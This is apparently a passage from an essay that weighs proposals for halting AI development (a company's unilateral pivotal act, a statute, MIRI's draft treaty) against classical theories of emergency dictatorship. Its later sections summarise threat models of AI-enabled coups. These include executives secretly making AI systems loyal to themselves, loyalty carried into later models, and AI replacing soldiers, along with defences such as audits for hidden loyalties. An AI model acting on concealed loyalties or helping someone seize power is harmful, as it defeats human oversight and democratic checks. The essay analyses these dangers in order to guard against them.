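Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

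Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough". Its head of federal affairs also said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because its chief executive's ideas about pacing AI development were too new to put into legal language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

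Congress was moving slowly even on less ambitious measures. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor.

The kill switch bill and Anthropic's draft would each let the government stop a particular model after it has done something dangerous or when a disaster is close, but neither would halt AI development. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would also have to control its use. To do this, a government would need a much broader statute.

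### Schmitt's questions put to each case

Schmitt's five questions work for a halting actor too. He never considered one, so the answers below are inferences from the proposals.

| Question | Company acting alone | Government under a statute | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Nobody; it appoints itself | The legislature, by passing the law | The member states, by joining |
| Which law is in force? | Existing law, which the company breaks where necessary | The constitution and the statute | National constitutions and the treaty |
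| What is the task? | To stop everyone else from building dangerous AI | To stop the models or the work that the statute describes | To prevent superintelligence until it is safe |
| What may it change? | Whatever its AI makes possible | What the statute allows and the courts uphold | Chips, training and research in member states, and supplies to other states |
| Who declares the end? | The company | A court, the legislature or an expiry date, if the statute provides one | The member states, probably through the Council |

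A government acting under a statute fits the commissarial model best. Anthropic's draft keeps the two Roman roles separate, since one body asks for the power to block a model and another decides whether to grant it. But Calvin's complaint shows the drawback of such a narrow commission. If the law makes a dangerous model too hard to block, officials may break the law in a real emergency, as Machiavelli warned.

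A statute also has to be public, or nobody can answer the questions. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was running a de facto licensing system for AI models under an unpublished framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, so they could not tell whether officials were exceeding their powers.

A statute gives a government no authority abroad. If Congress ordered a halt and the president enforced it by bombing a Chinese data centre, he might still be acting on a lawful commission, but to people in China the bombing would simply be an attack.

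The treaty body is commissarial towards its members, who agreed to its powers. States that stayed out gave it no commission, yet it would decide whether they could buy chips. Most countries would probably join if the United States and China insisted, as Scher and colleagues expect, but joining to escape sanctions is a rather weak form of consent.

### Can a company acting alone be commissarial?

There is a simple argument that a pivotal act can't be commissarial. Schmitt held that a commissarial dictator gets his task from an office that the existing constitution authorises to assign it. By Yudkowsky's definition, a pivotal act affects everyone alive and everyone born over a very long future. The rest of the argument is inference. No office has authority over all these people, so none could commission the act, and a company that carried it out would be acting without a commission.

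This argument sets too strict a condition, because a commission has to come from the order that the power protects but doesn't need the agreement of everyone affected. The Romans commissioned Fabius to fight Hannibal without Carthage's agreement, and his dictatorship was still commissarial because its purpose was to protect Rome's constitution.

The company still fails this easier test, because no parliament, president or court has asked it to act, even in its own country. If its government did ask, the company would become that government's agent. Its act would then be commissarial in its own country, but it would still be a hostile act against every other country.

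Someone who believes superintelligence will kill everybody can reply that necessity makes the missing commission irrelevant, because no constitution would survive human extinction. If a company learns on Monday that a competitor will switch on an uncontrollable system on Tuesday, waiting for parliament to vote would not protect the constitution or anyone's life.

The reply may show that the company should act, but not that anyone has commissioned it to. A passer-by who breaks down a door to put out a fire has probably done the right thing, but that gives him no official authority and no right to stay in the house afterwards to prevent another fire.

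The company would find it hard to give up its power, because factories can replace melted chips. It would have to keep watching the factories, and perhaps keep destroying what they make. It would also have decided for itself that the danger was real.

In Oren Gross's model, officials break the law openly and let the public judge them. This would help only if the public could still punish the company, and a company whose AI could destroy every GPU in the world would have little to fear from a prosecutor.

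The company would not necessarily be a sovereign dictator, since it might not claim to act for the people or want a new constitution. It would be neither kind of dictator if it destroyed the chips, surrendered to the police and gave up its AI. But if it stayed in control and said that humanity would have wanted this, it would closely resemble Schmitt's revolutionary party, which decides for itself when the people are free.

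### Is there an old normal to restore?

A second argument is that a halt always founds a new order, whichever of the three actors enforces it. Schmitt thought every dictatorship assumes some normal state of affairs, which a commissarial dictator restores. But a halt can't bring back the world before advanced AI, because the chips still exist and thousands of people know how to use them. To keep the world safe, the enforcer must go on inspecting data centres and restricting research, perhaps for generations.

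The facts in this argument come from the MIRI draft, while the conclusion is an inference from Schmitt.

By the draft's own figures, a halt that covered only large data centres could fail within a few years. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. If research continued at that pace for four years, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about nine days. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips, and why inspections would have to continue after the first few years.

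Such arrangements also tend to last. Scher and colleagues model parts of their draft on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which came into force in 1970. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

But the argument confuses two meanings of "normal". A commissarial dictator protects a constitution and doesn't have to remove every danger or restore all earlier conditions. When Finland ended its Covid emergency in June 2020, the virus was still spreading, but people could move freely again and the government had given up its special powers. A country could likewise keep permanent rules on AI chips while its parliament, courts and elections worked as before. Countries already have permanent rules on explosives and aircraft, and nobody thinks those rules replaced their constitutions.

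So a government that halts AI under a statute does have an order to restore. The argument that there is no such order is stronger against a treaty body, because no world constitution existed before it, and a council of two states that decides who may own powerful computers everywhere would be new. If parliaments ratify the treaty by their usual procedures, they use constituted power to create the council, so its founding is lawful and requires no sovereign dictatorship. This does not apply to states that the council coerces without their consent.

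The argument is strongest against the company acting alone, because the company would have to set up a permanent inspection regime without a legislature, and other people would have to live under rules they had no part in making.

### A task that can be finished

An actor enforcing a halt could avoid founding a new order if its task were narrow enough. A legislature or a group of states might commission it only to hold AI development where it is until a stated safety result is achieved. It would have no authority to design the world's permanent AI rules, redistribute the profits from AI or decide what superintelligence should be for.

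This would resemble the task of the Roman dictator who drove the nail into the temple wall. He needed great authority to do it, but everyone could see when he had finished.

The proposed conditions for lifting a halt are much less clear. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They add that world leaders may also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. The conditions in a public statement from late 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, are "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in".

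Reasonable people could disagree for decades about whether any of these conditions had been met. Adding unemployment to the list would make this worse, since no government has ever finished dealing with it. An actor who enforced a halt until everything on that list was resolved would be closer to Schmitt's absolute king, whose task never ended, than to the Roman dictator appointed to drive a nail.

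Suppose the law instead set a test. Independent researchers would secretly train 50 models to pursue hidden goals, and the halt would end once another team had found the goal in every model, twice, using a published method. Anyone could check the result. But a method that finds goals planted by humans might miss those that a superintelligence developed by itself, so the halt could end while the danger remained. A vaguer condition could cover that possibility, but somebody would have to decide what it meant. Alignment researchers could write a better test than this one, but they don't yet know enough to avoid this trade-off.

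Whoever enforced the halt would also need a successor. A safety method protects people only if every developer uses it, and a careless company could still train a system without it, so someone would have to make the method compulsory.

The actor enforcing the halt could let ordinary lawmakers decide on any new permanent rules. Its task would then stay commissarial even if the halt ended with such rules. Quintus Hortensius set a precedent in Rome when, as dictator, he proposed a lasting change to the constitution and let the voters decide.

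The difficult case is when the safety result exists but the lawmakers refuse to act on it. When the Senate rejected the compromise that Manius Valerius recommended, he resigned the dictatorship and left the decision with the senators. A halting actor that accepted its commission would also have to step down and leave the decision with the lawmakers, even if it was convinced that their mistake could kill everyone.

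## Testing an AI halt against the safeguards

Rossiter wrote his eleven tests for presidents and cabinets, but they also suit the actors that might halt AI. The table applies them to a company that disables everyone else's AI chips and then stays on guard, a government whose legislature has passed a one-year ban on large training runs, and the treaty body in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) draft. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to that draft, supplies most of the details in the last column. None of these actors exists yet, so the verdicts are about plans.

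| Test | Company acting alone | Government under a statute | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary to meet the danger | Unclear; the company judges this itself | Doubtful, since developers abroad can continue | Arguable, if the danger is as great as supporters think |
| Others create the power | Fails | Passes | Partly; states agree to it, but the US and China would run it |
| Ending provided for at the start | Fails | Passes | Partly; a review every three years, but no end date |
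| Legal basis | Fails | Passes | Passes for member states only |
| No more than the danger requires | Fails; it also destroys chips that nobody uses to train AI | Passes if courts can review each order | Partly; most home computers are exempt, but some research has to stop |
| No permanent measures | Fails | Mostly passes; training can resume | Mostly passes; the chips survive under guard |
| Broad representation | Fails | Depends on the opposition's role | Partly; two rivals share control, and other states have little |
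| Holders answer afterwards | Fails | Passes | Partly; the council reviews its own members' use of force |
| Others end the power | Fails | Passes | Partly; a state can leave after 12 months' notice |
| Ends when the danger does | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Return to the earlier condition | Fails | Partly; some AI rules would probably stay | Partly; inspections might have to continue |

The company fails nine of the eleven tests, and its results on the other two are unclear. The government does best, but a halt in one country would achieve the least. The treaty body has the strongest claim to be necessary, because it could stop nearly everyone, but it passes none of the other tests outright.

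### Starting and ending the halt

The draft treaty partly separates the person who acts in an emergency from the people who confirm the action. The director-general of its technical body may change key limits on AI training without approval, but needs the Executive Council's consent to keep the change for more than thirty days. If someone discovers a much cheaper way to train dangerous models, the director-general can tighten the limits immediately and then has thirty days to persuade the United States and China to keep them. Ackerman proposed a similar arrangement for terrorist attacks.

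Ending the halt is harder, because outsiders may not know whether the danger has passed. The technical body would test new models to decide where the limits belong. It could share summaries, but the details would stay secret unless the director-general thought releasing them was necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Secrecy makes sense for a test that reveals how to build something dangerous, but a parliament considering leaving the treaty would depend on information from the body whose powers were at stake.

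Rozenshtein sees a similar problem in the United States, where the president's own AI systems might soon assess threats and help determine what counts as an emergency. He suggests that Congress could limit emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days unless it renews them, though he expects any president to veto such a law. Even if the law passed, legislators would need their own experts and access to the models, because otherwise they would have to rely on a summary from the president's staff when voting on each renewal.

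### Measures that people can undo

Rossiter wanted the effects of emergency measures to be temporary, but making a halt to AI easy to undo also makes it easy to break. Scher and colleagues propose keeping existing chips in monitored data centres so that people can go on using current AI. They admit that a country might seize the chips on its territory and try to build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. If member countries instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

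Destroying the chips would make the halt more secure and require fewer inspectors afterwards. But it would leave members unable to change their minds, and it would harm people who use the chips for medicine or weather forecasts. Keeping the chips is the better choice for anyone who wants the halting power to remain temporary, but someone must guard them for as long as the halt lasts.

### Whether opponents share the power

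Rossiter worried about incumbents as well as would-be tyrants. In a passage quoted in *Is America at Risk of "Constitutional Dictatorship"?* (2018), he warned that emergency institutions suit reactionaries who don't want to overthrow the constitution and are interested only in "thwarting all legal and electoral attempts to dislodge them".

A halt could protect incumbent AI companies in much the same way. According to MIRI, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, over ten times the draft's limit for new models. Since people could still use existing models, the companies that owned the strongest ones might keep their customers for decades while the law stopped newcomers from catching up. Those companies would have a financial reason to say that the danger had not passed. A government could reduce the problem by giving opposition parties and smaller companies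 seats on the body that reviews the halt.

The treaty puts two rivals in charge, which is a stronger check than shared control by allies. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any monitored training run, and each country would use its own intelligence services to look for cheating. But the United States and China share an interest in keeping other countries behind them, and neither has much reason to defend the interests of Brazil or Nigeria.

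The two rivals would also judge each other's use of force. Under the draft, a state that attacks an AI project must explain its reasons publicly and stop once the project stops. The Executive Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Since the council decides unanimously, an attacking state with a seat could presumably block a finding against itself.

### Would the Roman restraints hold?

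A Roman dictator who wanted to keep power needed help from citizen soldiers, who had little reason to give it. The other magistrates also stayed in office and could oppose him. Anyone enforcing a halt today would also need help, from technicians, inspectors, police and perhaps troops.

Even dictators have always relied on other people, who might refuse an unlawful order, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Advanced AI could end that reliance. A leader could seize power with very few human supporters, or none, using AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

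"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state might insist that military AI obey him personally, and officials might agree because he is already commander-in-chief. The head of an AI company might secretly make its systems loyal to himself, and those systems could then build the same loyalty into every later generation, including the ones the army buys. Or a few people might have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to hack the army's robots or build their own.

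Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene, so a plotter would not need to control the whole army. Forethought also warns that a head of state might deploy AI hastily under emergency powers, with little oversight. A halt that a government imposed in a panic, days after a serious AI accident, could create that opportunity.

The company acting alone is the worst case here. If its AI could disable every rival's chips, the AI could probably also do much of what soldiers and officials do for a government, so the company might not need to replace an employee who resigned in protest.

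A treaty to halt AI development could protect people from dictators as well as from superintelligence, if governments agreed to it early enough. If development stopped before AI could replace soldiers, people would still have to enforce the halt, and they could refuse to help anyone abuse it.

That protection would be incomplete, because the draft leaves existing models in use and permits narrow systems, such as those for industrial automation. Rozenshtein argues that a president could gain much tighter control of the government with the tools available in 2025. Career officials have always been able to delay an order or quietly misread it. He cites a Pentagon video-analysis programme in which 20 people using AI do work that once took 2,000, which leaves fewer people who might refuse an order or tell a journalist about it.

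Roman dictators also gained prestige by resigning early. The same motive could work in a democracy, where a prime minister who ended a halt on time might win the next election. A chief executive whom nobody could remove might enjoy being admired, but would not need admiration to stay in power.

### Teaching AI to refuse

Forethought proposes three kinds of protection against AI-enabled coups:

- **Rules for AI and its users.** Developers would train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and divide control of it, so that no one person commanded enough for a coup.
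- **Technical enforcement.** Independent auditors would search models and their training data for hidden loyalties. Security would have to work even against the company's own executives, and a team of testers would try to defeat it.
- **More people with power to object.** Developers would share information about their strongest systems with legislators from all major parties, outside auditors and their own employees. They would also share access to those systems, though only with trusted bodies if the systems were dangerous.

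An AI soldier trained to refuse unlawful orders would partly replace the check once provided by the Roman farmer who would not march on his own assembly. But the law is least clear when a government most needs restraining. If an emergency expired at midnight and the president insisted that it had not, the robots guarding prisoners would have to decide whether the president was right. The report considers letting a committee settle what the law means, but points out that if AI always deferred to the committee, the committee could stage a coup itself.

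A powerful leader could also remove many of these protections. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the protections would still help, partly because some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. That seems right, because a president who had to cancel three contracts, dismiss the auditors and retrain every robot would give his opponents time to notice.

These protections would also make it hard for a company to carry out a pivotal act by force. An AI that obeyed the law would refuse to destroy other people's chips, and legislators and auditors could stop the plan if the company had told them what its systems could do. A company that intended to halt its competitors this way would therefore have to avoid the safeguards that might persuade the public to trust it.

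### The case for concentrated control

Some people would prefer a halting actor that is hard to remove. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats concentrated power as one of the world's most pressing problems but also sets out its possible benefits. A sole AI developer would have no competitors and so no commercial reason to neglect safety. If one country held all the power, great powers could not go to war with each other. Terrorists would also find it harder to make biological weapons with AI if only one actor had systems that could help.

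The guide adds that a completely secure ruler might have less reason to censor or torture people, since fear of losing power often drives autocrats to do so. He might even be a decent person who took control reluctantly, to stop others from building unsafe AI, which is how the founder of a company planning a pivotal act might describe herself.

80,000 Hours finds these arguments for a benevolent ruler unconvincing. Regulation, treaties and better alignment methods could reduce the same dangers without a single ruler. Like Critch, 80,000 Hours warns that trying to gain sole control could push competitors into taking greater risks.

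If the ruler turned out badly, people might have no way to remove him. A strike would achieve nothing if AI did all the work, and a ruler of the whole world would have no foreign enemies to overthrow him. Death might not end his rule either, because AI systems could continue to pursue his aims.

Sulla gives a little support to the idea that a secure ruler is harmless, since he retired once he had nobody left to fear. But he became secure by having his opponents killed, and his later restraint did not help the people on his proscription lists.

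The argument for concentrated control also lacks a distinction between a monopoly on AI and the power to enforce a ban. A treaty body could stop a race to superintelligence without having a superintelligence itself. This would provide much of the safety benefit, and the body's inspectors would still be people whom governments could dismiss. Forethought advises governments not to centralise AI development in one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Someone who thinks human extinction is likely will say it is necessary, but an enforced halt would be a less dangerous response than putting one group in charge of the most powerful AI.

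### A rising majority for a treaty council

A treaty council could limit its own power with Ackerman's escalator, under which each renewal needs more votes than the last. For example, a council of 20 states might vote every year on whether to continue the halt.

| Vote | Votes needed to continue | Votes that can end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | 11 | 10 |
| First renewal | 12 | 9 |
| Second renewal | 14 | 7 |
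| Every later renewal | 16 | 5 |

From the third renewal on, five states could end a halt that the other 15 wanted to keep. They might believe that the danger had passed, or they might want to sell chips, or an AI company might have promised to build a data centre in each of their capitals. The danger from superintelligence would be the same whatever their reasons.

Ackerman could accept this kind of risk for terrorism. But if a council ended an AI halt too early and a developer then built a superintelligence that escaped human control, the council could not restore the halt even with all 20 votes.

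A rising majority also suits a danger that fades or that the police gradually learn to handle. The danger from AI could grow during a halt, because anyone who evaded the research rules might find ways to train capable models with less computation. The council would then need more votes as violators became harder to stop.

One way around this is to use different rules for different powers. The ban on training superintelligence could continue until 12 of the 20 states voted to lift it, while the power to attack or impose sanctions on other countries would expire every year unless 16 voted to renew it. Five states could then take away the council's most dangerous powers without making superintelligence legal. But a ban with less force behind it might not stop a determined government, and nine states could keep the ban in place forever.

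### The risk of renewing too often

A small risk of permanent rule adds up when emergency powers are renewed repeatedly. Suppose a council renews its powers every year for ten years, and each renewal carries a 2 percent chance (an invented number) that the council, or a state that dominates it, entrenches itself so firmly that nobody can remove it. The chance of this happening at some point in the ten years is then about 18 percent.

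If each yearly renewal carries a 2 percent risk of entrenchment, the total risk over ten renewals is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. A halt might have to last for decades, and over thirty renewals the risk would be about 45 percent. If better safeguards cut the yearly risk to 1 percent, the total over ten years would fall to just under 10 percent.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year doesn't affect the next. The risk might instead fall as inspections became routine, or rise as the council gained informers and its opponents got used to obeying. Voting less often wouldn't make the council safer, because the danger comes from holding the power. A council that voted once in ten years would have ten years to entrench itself before anyone could vote it out.

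Whether an 18 percent risk is acceptable depends on what would happen without the halt. Someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone should accept that risk, since people might eventually recover from a bad government. The choice is much harder for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, especially if AI could make the bad government permanent.

### Which safeguards would still work

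Most of the older safeguards would still work if a government halted AI by statute. The legislature could start and end the halt, courts could review orders, and opposition members could inspect the evidence. An expiry date would also work, as long as human officials still had to carry out the orders and could refuse once the law had lapsed. The main addition would be independent experts to test AI models for the legislature.

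A treaty's safeguards depend on a rival power able to enforce them. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a state that gives notice to leave must cooperate for 12 months while the other members make sure it can't go on to build superintelligence. The other members could probably enforce this against a small country. If the United States gave notice, China might be the only state strong enough to enforce it, and might decide that doing so was not worth a war.

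Any end date for the council's powers would also restrain the United States and China only while each could resist the other. If one of them gained a decisive lead in military AI during the halt, the treaty could lose most of its protective effect even if all its rules stayed in place. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the military uses of existing AI as well as the training of new models.

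Nearly every safeguard fails when the company acts alone. Only good faith remains, without the rivals and citizen soldiers who backed it up in Rome.
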